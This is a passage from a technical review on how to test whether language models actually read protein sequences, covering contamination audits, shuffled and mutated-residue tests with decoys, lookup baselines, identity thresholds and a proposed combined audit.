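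No model from another company had a gap above 2.9 points. The latest Claude models very likely gained this ability from a large number of protein sequences, since three papers about a family are unlikely to teach a model to predict its members better than ProGen3 does. The result doesn't show whether Anthropic deliberately included protein databases or collected them along with other web data.

In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) repeated part of the test with the same prompt. They used one protein from each of 68 families and two cut points per protein, which gave 136 questions on real sequences. The published accuracy on those questions was 58.8% for Fable 5.2 and about 40% for Opus 5.5, slightly higher than on the full set.

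| Model and effort setting | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap | Shuffled | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 29.4 | 18.4 to 40.4 | 11.8% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5.2, low | 17.6 | 9.6 to 26.5 | 7.4% | 25.0% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 11.8 | 3.7 to 20.6 | 7.4% | 19.1% |
| Opus 5.5, low | 7.4 | −1.5 to 16.2 | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Opus 4.6, low | −2.2 | −7.4 to 2.9 | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | −1.5 | −8.1 to 5.1 | 10.4% | 8.8% |

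The replication confirms that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 do better on real sequences, but it doesn't confirm the size of the difference. Even at high effort, Fable 5.2 got 56 of the 136 questions right, compared with 80 in the original test. Mungall and Joachimiak suspect two causes for the lower score, neither of which they tested. One is that their command-line tool added text to each prompt. The other is that the tool sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities, whereas Tu and Chen asked for the most probable answer wherever a model allowed it. If a model gives the right residue a probability of 60%, taking the most probable answer gets the question right every time, but random sampling gets it right only 60% of the time.

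The two tests also gave different results on reasoning. Tu and Chen kept reasoning off or at the lowest setting, and in their data answers without it were as accurate as those with it. In the replication, raising the effort setting added 16 points to Fable 5.2's accuracy on real sequences.

### Memorised sequences or learned family patterns

A model could predict the next residue because it has memorised the sequence, or because it has learned which residues usually occur at each position in the family, much as a profile does. It could also be copying from a memorised relative, which would be homology transfer at the level of single residues. If two proteins are 60% identical, copying the relative's residue at each aligned position is right 60% of the time. Tu and Chen excluded only relatives at 90% identity or more, so Fable 5.2 could in principle have reached 54% by copying.

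Both the latest Claude models and protein language models do better on larger protein families. Tu and Chen extended this comparison to 257 families, some with as few as 20 known proteins. The trend is evidence that the models haven't simply memorised each test sequence, because a sequence with no near-copies should be about as easy to memorise in a small family as in a large one. It is weaker evidence against copying from a relative, because a protein in a large family is more likely to have a fairly close relative.

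A second test makes both kinds of recitation less likely. It used 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, which Tu and Chen say was after the models' training cutoff, and that had no earlier relative at 50% identity or more. The latest Claude models could still predict them. The models can't have memorised sequences that were unavailable during training, and copying from the closest relative would be right less than half the time. Learned family patterns are therefore the best explanation for most of the ability, although the models may well have memorised some of the 668 older proteins too.

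A sharper test would look at positions where a protein has a residue that is unusual for its family. A model that relies on family patterns should usually predict the common residue there and be wrong, while a model that has memorised the sequence should give the unusual one. A profile built without the test protein would provide the baseline. The test might not require new queries, because the public repository contains the test sets and all the models' replies, according to Toolome's directory entry *LLM-bioseq-probe*.

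Neither explanation implies that the models know what these proteins do. The families have no known function, so the test can detect exposure to sequences but not to annotations. For the well-annotated proteins in protein-text benchmarks, it matters whether the training data paired sequences with names. A standard UniProt download puts a header with the protein's name and species above each sequence. If Anthropic's data kept those headers, the models trained on names and sequences together, and may be recalling a Swiss-Prot protein's record when they answer correctly. If the data contained only the sequences, the models would have had to connect them with names in some other way.

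The splits and filters behind Prot-Inst-OOD don't protect against exposure during pretraining. Without retrieved records, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash scored around zero or one on that set. This is consistent with Tu and Chen, who found no sign of sequence training in the GPT and Gemini models they tested. A high score from Fable 5.2 would be much harder to interpret.

### Auditing a closed model

Next-residue prediction is a form of completion test, in which the auditor supplies part of a text and checks whether the model can continue it. A long exact continuation is better evidence of memorisation than one correct letter. If each residue had an independent 54% chance of being right, ten in a row would occur about once in 500 attempts (0.54¹⁰ ≈ 0.002). But conserved residues often sit next to each other, so the chances aren't independent, and the auditor needs to know how often a profile or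 a protein language model produces equally long correct runs.

An audit of protein-text benchmarks should also test whether the model already knows the annotations. One could give the model the protein's name and species without the sequence and ask the benchmark question. A correct answer would show that the model can answer from what it knows about the name. To test whether the model has seen the sequence together with its record, one could give only the sequence and ask for the UniProt accession number. Accessions are arbitrary codes that can't be inferred from biology, so a model that often gave the right one must have trained on both together. Failure would prove little, since a model might remember an enzyme's function but not its accession.

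Negative results are generally weak evidence. Opus 5.5 had a clear advantage on real sequences in the original test, but in the replication at low effort, the interval for its advantage included zero. Neon showed no advantage, yet it detected most of the altered catalytic residues in another of Mungall and Joachimiak's tests. Models may also refuse the task, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for 97% of the requests in which Tu and Chen started its reply with part of a sequence for it to continue.

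Asking a model whether it recognises a protein doesn't reliably show whether it saw that protein in pretraining. When Mungall and Joachimiak did this for 12 proteins, Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise four, more than any other model, but scored lowest at predicting their structures.

Auditors can also compare a model's accuracy on material from before and after its training cutoff, as Rong and colleagues did with entries from 2020 and 2025. Such comparisons need well-matched proteins and a known cutoff, which providers don't always disclose. The sequences may also be older than the records. For example, eight of the same 12 proteins, chosen because their structures were released in August 2026 or later, already had UniProt accessions.

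Sequences that have never been published avoid the dating problem. A laboratory could test a model on proteins from an unreleased genome, or on artificial members of a known family. Success would rule out memorisation of those exact sequences, though not of their relatives. But a protein-text benchmark also needs correct answers, which for an unpublished protein means doing the experiments first. The test set may also be usable only once, because after sending the sequences to a provider's servers, the laboratory may be unable to check whether the next model trained on them.

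## Shuffled and mutated sequences given to general-purpose models

Most of the tests so far use natural proteins and vary how closely they resemble a model's training data. Other tests remove the sequence, shuffle it or replace a critical residue. The model's answer should change if it depends on the sequence, but some of these changes should make no difference if it comes from a family label or a retrieved record.

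### Taking the sequence out of the prompt

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Tokenization*, argue that language models get little from raw amino-acid sequences and do better with the output of bioinformatics tools, given as text. They asked seven models about proteins' functions, pathways and locations in the cell, giving each model the sequence alone, the tool output alone (which they call context), and both. The context describes the domains that InterProScan finds in the protein and lists Gene Ontology (GO) terms, mostly from its closest relative in Swiss-Prot. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers from 0 to 100 against extracts from the proteins' database entries.

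| Model | Sequence only | Context only | Both | Effect of adding the sequence to the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 43.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 | −2.1 |
| Evolla | 59.9 | 74.0 | 70.5 | −3.5 |
| NatureLM | 6.8 | 39.5 | 38.9 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 85.0 | 86.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 87.2 | 87.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 39.8 | 75.8 | 76.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.5 | 85.0 | 85.9 | +0.9 |

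The first three models are specialised for science and the other four are general. All of them date from 2025 or earlier.

With the sequence alone, no general model scored above 20 on function. Most of their points came from the location questions, where a model can do fairly well by naming common places such as the cytoplasm. Zhuang and colleagues didn't run the questions with neither sequence nor context, so it is unclear how much of the 40 points is guesswork. (Qwen3's 39.5 is also higher than its scores on all three types of question, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.)

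In Zhuang and colleagues' table, adding the sequence to the context lowers four scores and raises three, although they write that it "consistently" lowers performance. All three specialised models did worse with the sequence. The general models' scores changed by a point or less, and the table has no error bars, so the safest reading is that the sequence made no difference to them.

The models may still have been able to read the sequence. The context often contained the answer already, so even a perfect reader would have gained little from the sequence. For example, one question concerns A6LHQ9, a bacterial protein thought to sit at the tip of fimbriae, hair-like structures that help bacteria stick to surfaces. Its context included a domain description mentioning a "putative fimbrium tip subunit". Overall, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.0 with the GO terms alone, one point less than with the full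 context. Most of the benefit of context therefore came from homology transfer.

Without the context, the model described A6LHQ9 as a chitin-binding protein and cited the short motifs DGDG, NGAN, TGS and QGN as evidence, but none of them occurs in the sequence. This example shows much more clearly than any of the averages that the model failed to read the sequence.

The comparison also does not show that sequences are a poor source of information. On a separate test of full EC numbers, CLEAN, a specialised predictor that uses only the sequence, had an F1 of 0.408, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with context had 0.406.

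Zhuang and colleagues also tested the method on unpublished proteins that their own laboratory had characterised. With context, DeepSeek-V3 correctly classified all 20 rhodopsins (light-sensitive proteins) and 36 of 37 PETases (enzymes that break down a common plastic). The sequences were new, but the tools could still recognise their families. The paper's results for the specialised models are inconsistent. The main text reports that Evolla scored 80% on rhodopsins and very poorly on PETases, but the figures attribute those results to Intern-S1 and show Evolla scoring 5% on rhodopsins and 84% on PETases.

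### Why lookup cannot pass a mutation test

Testing whether a model reads the sequence requires questions that can't be answered from retrieved records. Replacing a single important residue creates such questions, because the mutant and the original have the same nearest neighbour, so retrieval returns the same record for both.

Suppose that someone changes an aspartate (D) to an asparagine (N) at position i of a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. Only one column of each alignment changes, so the score against a training protein t becomes

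S(mutant, t) = S(original, t) − s(D, tᵢ) + s(N, tᵢ)

where s is the score for a pair of residues and tᵢ is the residue that t has in that column. In BLOSUM62, BLAST's usual scoring table, D against D is worth 6 points and N against D is worth 1. Every relative with the aspartate therefore loses the same 5 points, or about 2 bits, from a total that can run to hundreds of bits. Their order stays the same, and lookup returns the same annotation as before. A relative that also has asparagine there would gain 5 points, so it could take first place only if it had been within 10 points of the top. If the database contains the original protein, the mutant will match it everywhere except at one position.

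Tool-derived context has the same weakness, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. They changed two residues in an enzyme that oxidises glucose and ran InterProScan and BLAST again. The tools returned the same two domains and five GO terms. A language model given only this context couldn't have distinguished the mutant from the original enzyme.

Some models that do receive the sequence may lose the mutation on the way. Evolla, like Protein2Text, compresses the output of a protein encoder into a fixed number of vectors for the language model. Zhuang and colleagues changed one to four residues in a sample protein and measured how far the vectors moved at each stage. At the encoder, the cosine similarity between original and mutant was 0.980 to 0.995. After compression it was above 0.9999. For two vectors of about equal length,

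distance / length ≈ √(2 · (1 − cosine))

so the mutations moved the encoder's output by roughly 10–20% of its length and the compressed output by less than 1.5%.

Compression did much less damage to information about protein families. Zhuang and colleagues grouped proteins by their vectors and compared the groups with MMseqs2 clusters. Agreement fell only from 0.945 to 0.916 after compression, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model with this design could therefore recognise a family quite well but barely detect a mutation. However, the mutation test covered only one protein, and nobody asked Evolla about the mutants. A language model can still use a small difference between vectors if it has learned to detect it.

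General-purpose models receive the letters themselves, so a mutation at least reaches them intact.

### Replacing a catalytic residue, and a decoy

In November 2026, Mungall and Joachimiak tested whether general-purpose models respond to mutations. They took 20 active kinases from Swiss-Prot and made two mutants of each. In one, they replaced an aspartate that accepts a proton during the reaction with asparagine, which has almost the same shape but can't accept the proton. In the other, they replaced a lysine that binds ATP, the source of the phosphate, with methionine. They also took 20 other enzymes and changed one active-site residue in each to alanine, the usual choice for removing a residue's chemistry. For every sequence, they asked the models which catalytic residues were present, which were missing, and whether the protein was active.

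A model could pass this test by calling every altered protein inactive, so Mungall and Joachimiak also made decoys, which have the same type of substitution in the same protein but at a position with no known role. Two enzymes had no suitable position, which left 38 proteins with 58 mutants and 58 decoys. The table shows how many sequences each model called active.

| Method | Normal enzymes | Catalytic residue replaced | Decoys |
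|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 38 of 38 | 3 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 37 of 38 | 8 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low effort | 34 of 38 | 45 of 58 | 50 of 58 |
| Lookup, expected result | 38 of 38 | 58 of 58 | 58 of 58 |

The last row shows the results that the argument above predicts for lookup, which nobody ran on these sequences. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 gave very different results from those predicted for lookup, so they must be using something other than the nearest relative's annotation. A family label can't explain their answers either, because the normal enzyme, mutant and decoy all belong to the same family.

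Opus 4.6 barely separated the three groups, but the comparison is unfair to it because it received the decoys only at low effort. High effort helped mainly with the aspartate mutants, where it called only 2 of 20 active. It still called 17 of the 20 lysine mutants and 14 of the 20 mutants of other enzymes active, despite using about eight times as many reasoning tokens as Fable 5.2.

The models also had to name the missing residue, which is harder than calling a protein inactive. The next table shows how many of the 20 mutants had their substituted position correctly identified by each model. Gemini 4 Neon ran at low effort and the Claude models at high effort.

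| Mutation | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinase aspartate to asparagine | 20 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Kinase lysine to methionine | 20 | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| Other active-site residue to alanine | 17 | 15 | 11 | 2 |

Mutations of the aspartate were the easiest to catch, perhaps because it belongs to the HRD motif (histidine, arginine, aspartate), which many papers on kinases describe. A model could find the aspartate by looking for the motif in roughly the right part of the sequence. This would explain why Neon caught all 20 aspartate mutants despite showing no advantage at predicting the next residue of real proteins. Neon's results are harder to interpret, though, because its test included no decoys.

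Mungall and Joachimiak kept the decoys away from annotated sites and, in the kinases, from the most conserved motifs. A model that flagged any break in a conserved pattern would therefore produce the same results as one that recognised what each residue does. Substitutions at positions that are highly conserved but not catalytic would help to distinguish the two.

Nobody measured the activity of the mutants or decoys, so the test measures only whether a model's answer changes at the right position. That the mutants are inactive is a prediction. It is reasonable for most of them, but some enzymes keep working without a residue that looks essential.

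The test also lacks a baseline that does more than lookup. A simple program could align each sequence with a reviewed relative and check whether the annotated catalytic residues are still there. It should do extremely well, because the mutations were placed at annotated positions. The results therefore give no reason to prefer Fable 5.2 to ordinary software for this job, though they do show that a general-purpose model can do it without an alignment.

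### ROP17, one kinase with two mutations

When the parasite *Toxoplasma* infects a cell, it surrounds itself with a protective compartment. Panas, Ferrel and colleagues (2019), in *Translocation of Dense Granule Effectors across the Parasitophorous Vacuole Membrane*, found that the parasite needs its kinase ROP17 to export the proteins that take control of the host cell.

Mungall and Joachimiak changed the aspartate at position 436 to asparagine. Fable 5.2 checked the parts of a kinase in turn and found the glycine-rich loop, the lysine and a second aspartate (in the DFG motif) intact. It then detected HGN in place of the HRD motif, inferred that the protein had lost its catalytic base, and classified it as a pseudokinase (a kinase-like protein without kinase activity).

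ROP17 normally has HGD at this point, where the textbook motif is HRD. Fable 5.2 correctly accepted the glycine and flagged the asparagine. A check for HRD alone would have rejected the normal protein too.

Fable 5.2 did less well when the lysine was changed to methionine. Its answer mentioned the methionine but classified the protein as active, on the grounds that a nearby lysine would take over. The experimenters had removed the lysine from a working kinase, and the model had no evidence for a replacement. The idea has a precedent in the human kinase WNK1, which lacks the usual lysine and is active because it uses one in a different part of the sequence.

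Something similar happened with a glucuronosyltransferase, an enzyme that attaches a sugar acid to other molecules. In the normal protein, Fable 5.2 named the glutamate at position 318 as the catalytic residue. When that residue was changed to alanine, it named the glutamate at position 317 and again called the protein active. In both cases the model seems to have assumed that a member of this family works, then picked a residue to fit that assumption. This is a subtle form of the error found in homology transfer, and a fluent explanation makes it harder to spot.

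The model's explanations may not describe how it produced its answers. The counts in the decoy test are better evidence because they depend only on those answers.

ROP17 also shows why recall is hard to exclude. Researchers had published on its kinase activity years before these models existed. The mutant is a new sequence with no record of its own, so a model can't have memorised the answer. But the model could have recognised the parent protein and recalled which residues its activity needs. It would then be combining recall with reading, since it would still have to check the sequence for those residues.

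### YrfG, where the database may be wrong

For two of the 20 other enzymes, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon all identified a different catalytic residue from the one listed in UniProt. One is YrfG, an enzyme that removes phosphate from nucleotides. UniProt lists its key residue as the aspartate at position 9, but all three models chose the aspartate at position 16. They called the mutant active because it still had the aspartate at position 16, and the test marked this answer wrong.

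Mungall and Joachimiak investigated which residue is the key one in YrfG, without using the models' answers as evidence. They aligned YrfG with 11 reviewed relatives. Seven of these have a key residue supported by experiments, and in all seven it lines up with position 16 of YrfG. In two predicted structures, the aspartate at position 16 is within 3.3 ångströms of the magnesium ion that the reaction needs, while the one at position 9 is more than 20 ångströms away. Position 16 is very probably correct, although no experiment has tested either residue directly and the predicted structures are partly based on distant relatives.

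UniProt's annotation of YrfG was transferred from a related protein, and the transfer apparently put the label seven residues too early. Scoring against copied annotations like this one can penalise a method that gets the biology right.

The YrfG result is also some evidence that the models were not repeating the protein's UniProt entry, since they would then have chosen position 9. They may have chosen position 16 based on what they had learned about the protein's family, but they still had to find the matching residue in this sequence.

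The other disputed enzyme is the yeast protein ENV9, in which UniProt and the models chose neighbouring serines, at positions 172 and 173. The evidence favours the models here too, though less clearly. Excluding these two proteins leaves 18 mutants, of which Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each called only 1 active and Neon called 6.

### Natural kinases that the database calls inactive

Pseudoenzymes should be a more realistic test than artificial mutants, because evolution has already removed their activity. Mungall and Joachimiak included 20 proteins that have a kinase fold and "inactive" in their Swiss-Prot names. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each classified 18 of them as inactive, and Neon classified 19.

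These scores are much less impressive than the results on mutants. In 17, 17 and 19 of those answers respectively, the name the model gave the protein already contained "inactive" or "pseudokinase". The models probably recognised the protein and repeated its label.

That label is doubtful for at least two of the 20. In a test tube, the kinase parts of the plant proteins RLK902 and RKL1 attached phosphate to themselves, which an inactive kinase can't do. All three models, and Opus 4.6 at high effort, still called both inactive. One laboratory assay doesn't establish what these proteins do in the plant, but it shows that an answer can match the database name without being correct.

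The worm protein kin-32 has all the usual kinase motifs, and Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon classified it as active for that reason. Swiss-Prot lists it as inactive because it showed no measurable activity when researchers produced it in mouse cells, though they thought it might still be active in the worm. If kin-32 is inactive, checking the known catalytic residues would not have revealed that.

### Domains in real and shuffled proteins

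Mungall and Joachimiak next asked the models to name the domains in 60 proteins and give the start and end of each, and checked the answers against the Pfam database. Forty-five of the proteins were a loosely drawn sample from bacteria and archaea that curators had not reviewed. The other 15 belonged to obscure families of unknown function from Tu and Chen's earlier study. The models also received a shuffled copy of each protein, with the same amino acids in random order.

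| Result | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct family named, sampled proteins | 39 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 20 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Correct family named, obscure families | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Correct among all domains predicted | 62 of 70 | 45 of 51 | 23 of 28 | 9 of 40 |
| Shuffled sequences given any domain | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 28 of 60 |

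When Fable 5.2 named the right family, it also placed the domain accurately. The overlap between its boundaries and Pfam's averaged 86% of the total stretch the two covered. In the SeqStudio tests, GPT-5 had named the right family for 24% of new proteins from sequence alone. Fable 5.2's result looks like a large improvement in about a year, although the proteins and grading were different.

The shuffled copies show that the models use the order of the residues. A model that guessed common domains, or judged by which amino acids are plentiful, would have assigned domains to shuffled sequences too. Opus 4.6 assigned domains to nearly half of them at high effort, but to only 5 of 60 in an earlier run, apparently at low effort. The stronger models predicted membrane-crossing segments in 12 to 15 of the shuffled sequences. These predictions needn't be mistakes, because shuffling can by chance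 group enough oily residues to make such a segment plausible.

However, alignment can pass the shuffling test, although it cannot pass the mutation test. A search with a sensible E-value limit would find relatives of the real protein and none for the shuffled one. The domain results are therefore evidence only of family recognition, which is what the question tests. Pfam's profile searches produced the reference answers, so running that software would give a perfect score.

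The results also hint that the models recognised families from the sequence rather than just recalling records. Two of the proteins have implausible names in UniProt. One is a membrane protein of just 128 residues that its submitter called a glycerol dehydrogenase. Neither Fable 5.2 nor Opus 5.5 repeated either name.

In this test and the structure test below, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 ran through a command-line tool. Its settings may have given the models extra context or access to connected tools in some calls, which casts some doubt on both sets of results. Mungall and Joachimiak fixed this problem before running the decoys.

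### Recently released structures

The remaining test used proteins whose structures the Protein Data Bank released from August 2026 onwards. Twelve of them had less than 30% sequence identity to every protein whose structure was released before June 2026. The models had to predict which parts of each protein form helices and strands, which pairs of residues far apart in the sequence touch in the folded protein, and what the protein does.

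Fable 5.2 assigned 76% of residues correctly to helix, strand or neither. Choosing the most common of the three for every residue of a protein would give 57%. These assignments can be predicted largely from local patterns in the sequence, so contacts between residues far apart in the chain are a better test of whether a model knows the overall fold. The models listed pairs at least 24 residues apart that they expected to lie within 8 ångströms of each other. Fable 5.2 got 37% of its pairs right, Neon 28% and Opus 5.5 19%, compared with 2% for random pairs. Twelve proteins are too few to rank the three models reliably, but all three scored far above chance.

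The averages hide large differences between proteins, as these results for Fable 5.2 show.

| Protein | Helix and strand accuracy | Best constant guess | Correct contacts | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4BP2, a polynucleotide kinase | 76% | 53% | 18 of 19 | Correct |
| ASPRV1, an aspartic protease | 75% | 45% | 15 of 20 | Correct |
| PanG, a ketopantoate reductase | 84% | 63% | 12 of 15 | Partly correct |
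| desE2D, a designed protein | 72% | 60% | 11 of 20 | Correct |
| AtDUC1, a deubiquitinase | 75% | 39% | 2 of 19 | Correct |
| A designed cysteine protease | 79% | 43% | 0 of 20 | Wrong |
| NosH, a guanidine prenyltransferase | 82% | 86% | 0 of 19 | Wrong |

The first four proteins account for about two-thirds of Fable 5.2's correct contacts. Three of them belong to well-studied families, so the model may have recognised each family and recalled its typical fold. The fourth, desE2D, is artificial and can't have inherited its fold through evolution, but designers often use simple, regular shapes that may be easier to predict.

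Fable 5.2 identified the function of 5 of the 12 proteins and was partly right about 2 more. Opus 5.5 got 4 right, and Neon got 2. Two instances of a Claude model graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and no biologist checked them. Most of the correct answers were again for proteins from large, familiar families.

One of the five is also doubtful, because the model may have learned the protein's function from a preprint. Fable 5.2 suggested that AtDUC1 might be a deubiquitinase, an enzyme that removes a small protein tag from other proteins, although the database described the protein quite differently. A preprint had reported this function in December 2025, eight months before the structure came out.

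The wrong answers look like homology transfer from an unsuitable relative. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both described the designed protease as a natural bacterial surface protein with no catalytic activity, and Fable 5.2 assigned NosH to a family of enzymes that break down vitamin B1. Both models worded these wrong answers as confidently as their correct ones.

Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run AlphaFold or any other structure predictor on these proteins, so the scores are evidence of some ability but don't show how it compares with specialised tools.

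One version of ASPRV1 also repeated the mutation test by accident, because the researchers who solved its structure had replaced the catalytic aspartate with asparagine. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 weren't asked about activity, but both pointed out the change and judged the protein to be probably inactive. Neon missed it. This is a single protein, and Fable 5.2 had recognised it, but this time nobody had told the models to look for missing residues.

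### Ranking variants by measured effect

Laboratories can make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works, and ProteinGym collects many of these experiments. Arora, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them in *PG-LLM*, a benchmark that gives a general-purpose model the normal sequence, a description of the experiment and a list of variants to rank. It has 276 tasks, 217 from ProteinGym and 59 from recent studies, and the models get no tools, alignments or structures. The reference answers are measurements, which avoids assuming that a mutant is inactive when most mutations don't simply switch a protein on or off.

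Lookup can't do this task at all. The variants of a protein normally share the same nearest neighbour, so they would all be tied.

According to Mungall and Joachimiak, the best of the 13 general-purpose models in the benchmark outperformed most predictors that use only the sequence but scored below the leading specialist predictor.

This goes further than the catalytic-residue test, since most variants in such experiments don't involve a well-known motif. But a model can still predict some effects from general chemistry. For example, swapping leucine for isoleucine is usually harmless and putting a proline in the middle of a helix is usually harmful, whatever the protein does.

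Comparing a model's scores on proteins with many and with few known relatives would help show what it relies on. A method that relied on conservation within a protein family should do better on proteins with many relatives, as the latest Claude models did when predicting the next residue. If a model did equally well on both groups, it would more likely be ranking variants by general rules and by what it infers from the description of the experiment. Ranking the same variants with BLOSUM62 alone would show how well the simplest of those rules perform.

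## What each check rules out, and how to combine them

A correct benchmark answer can come from record recall, homology transfer, family recognition or residue tracking, and none of the checks in the preceding sections rules out all but one of these. But each check misses different explanations, so one can often rule out an explanation that another can't. The table lists what a good result on each check would rule out.

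| Check, and a good result | Rules out | Leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup baseline: the model clearly beats it | Copying the closest training protein's answer | Record recall, transfer from several relatives, family recognition, residue tracking | Minutes of computing |
| Cluster split: the score holds up | Transfer from close relatives in the fine-tuning data | Record recall, transfer from distant relatives, family recognition, residue tracking | Retraining the model |
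| Held-out family: the score holds up | Homology transfer and family recognition learned in fine-tuning | Anything learned in pretraining, residue tracking | Retraining, and fewer usable questions |
| Identity cap on retrieval: the score holds up | Transfer from close relatives in the database | Transfer from distant relatives, and anything the model learned in training | A new run for each cap |
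| Date cutoff: the model does well on new entries | Recall of the new entry | Recall of an older record or paper, and the other three explanations | Waiting for new entries, again for each new model |
| Contamination audit: no sign of exposure | Very little, unless the sequences are unpublished | All four | Thousands of queries per model |
| Shuffled input: the correct answers disappear | Guessing from the question or the amino-acid composition | All four | One more query per protein |
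| Residue change: the answer changes for catalytic residues but not for decoys | Repeating a record, a relative's annotation or a family label | Recalling which residues matter and checking for them, reacting to any conserved position, residue tracking | Expert choice of residues, and experiments to confirm the effect |
| Laboratory or curator check: the answer is correct | Credit for repeating a wrong reference answer | All four | Expert time or an experiment for each protein |

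A model that ties with lookup may still give answers that depend on individual residues, because most natural proteins do what their closest relatives do and so give the model no chance to outperform lookup. But if a model describes a mutant without its catalytic residue as a working enzyme, its answer evidently doesn't depend on that residue.

In "Shuffled and mutated sequences given to general-purpose models", Fable 5.2 detected nearly all the missing catalytic residues, but it could have recalled from papers which residues the original proteins need. Repeating the test on proteins that first became public after the model's training would make that much less likely. "Tests built from newly recorded proteins" used date cutoffs, but these left each new protein's relatives in the older records, so its tests also need a lookup baseline restricted to those records.

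### Why 30% identity is not a wall

Many researchers treat 30% sequence identity as the point below which homology transfer stops working. *AMix-2* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProteinArena, a benchmark that tests this directly. Its proteins entered Swiss-Prot in 2025 or later, and the main test keeps only those with less than 30% identity to every sequence released before 2025.

The researchers ran a lookup baseline on two classification tasks. They list it as BLAST, but the program was DIAMOND, a faster alternative. It found the full EC number for 21 of 99 enzymes. The other task uses CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure and ancestry at four levels, and lookup was right for 52 of 118 proteins. The structure search program Foldseek was right for 26 of the enzymes and 102 of the CATH proteins. These counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

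On the CATH task, lookup was correct at all four levels for the same 52 proteins and wrong for the other 66 even at the first level, which has only a few classes. Copying from unrelated proteins would sometimes have given the right class by luck, so the search probably found nothing for those 66 and found relatives from the right group for the other 52.

Rost's length-dependent cut-off makes this less surprising. The cut-off is about 20% identity for 300 aligned residues, so a pair with 29% identity over that length is well within the range where alignment works.

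The way researchers calculate identity can also let close relatives through. Suppose a test protein has 600 residues, including a 150-residue domain that is 70% identical to part of a training protein. Dividing the 105 matching residues by the aligned length gives 70% identity, but dividing them by the test protein's full length gives 17.5%. The pair would pass a 30% cap on the second measure, although lookup could easily copy the domain's annotation.

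An average is an even weaker guarantee than a cap. *ProtTeX-CC* describes an external test set whose proteins each have less than 30% average similarity to the training proteins. If the average is over the whole training set, almost any protein would qualify. For example, a test protein with 50 relatives at 90% identity in a training set of 100,000 would average only 10.04% if the other training proteins matched it at 10%. The highest similarity is the useful number, because lookup needs only one good relative.

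Averaging the highest similarities over a test set also hides how much they vary between proteins. An average of 60%, about what the later measurement found for Prot-Inst-OOD, could mean that every test protein has a relative at 60%, or that half have one at 90% and the rest have only a chance match at 30%. In the second case, a model could do well on the half with close relatives by copying and fail completely on the rest.

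### Holding out whole families

A stricter design holds out whole protein families for the test set. One could assign proteins to families with Pfam's profiles. Proteins with several domains belong to several families, so any families that share a protein have to stay in the same set. This can produce a few very large groups, which one would have to keep in training or break up by removing the proteins that connect them.

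The choice of questions matters more than in an ordinary split. Questions about a family's name are unsuitable because the name is missing from training along with the family. It is better to ask about properties found in many unrelated families, such as zinc binding, location in the cell, or the general type of reaction a protein catalyses.

Trypsin and subtilisin would make a good test case because they share their active-site chemistry but no ancestor. A model could train on trypsin and its relatives, then answer questions about subtilisin. Neither homology transfer nor family recognition learned from the training set would help, but a model that had learned how the catalytic residues work together might succeed. A general-purpose model has already read about subtilisin, so the test would be much more informative for a model whose pretraining also excluded subtilisin's family. Pretraining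 such a model is expensive, although Szymborski and Emad did something similar for small protein language models.

Families can also resemble one another. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* cites a measurement on DIPS, a dataset of protein complexes that researchers had split by family. About 53% of the test interactions still had a near-duplicate in training, judged by the structure of the contact surface. Searching across the split with Foldseek or a profile program would reveal at least some of the similarities between families.

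Wu and colleagues made the test set in "Prot-Inst-OOD, a test set rebuilt so that lookup fails" by removing the items that lookup solves, which is very different from holding out families. Suppose a family has ten enzymes, nine with label X and one with label Y. Holding out the family puts all ten in the test set, so the model has no relatives in training to copy from. With the lookup filter, the nine X enzymes tend to end up in training, while the Y enzyme stays in the test set and has nine close relatives in training whose label is wrong for it.

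The first design tests whether a model can answer correctly without relatives, and the second tests whether it can do so when the relatives are misleading. Both are useful, but only the first scores lookup fairly.

### A combined audit

The checks work best on a single set of test proteins, with the results kept for each protein. A reasonable procedure has six steps.

1. Run lookup and a profile search on the same labelled records that the model could use, matched by question type. For a fine-tuned model these are its training data, and for a retrieval system its database. Add a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.
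2. For every test protein, record the identity, aligned length and E-value of its closest relative in that pool. Report scores by identity band, with a separate band for proteins that have no significant match.
3. Subtract lookup's score from the model's for each protein, and average the differences within each band. Do the same for the profile search.
4. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole families.
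5. In each band, give the model shuffled copies of some proteins, mutants without a catalytic residue, and decoys with a harmless change.
6. State what each component of the model may have seen in pretraining: sequences, descriptions, or records that contain both.

The third step uses a simple formula. If mᵢ and lᵢ are the model's and lookup's scores on protein i, and band b contains n_b proteins, the gain over lookup is

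G_b = (1 / n_b) · Σ (mᵢ − lᵢ)

where the sum runs over the proteins in the band. Scores can be 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or partial marks such as entity F1. A positive gain in the lowest band means that the model has something the closest relative doesn't supply. If the profile search shows the same gain, family recognition is enough to explain it.

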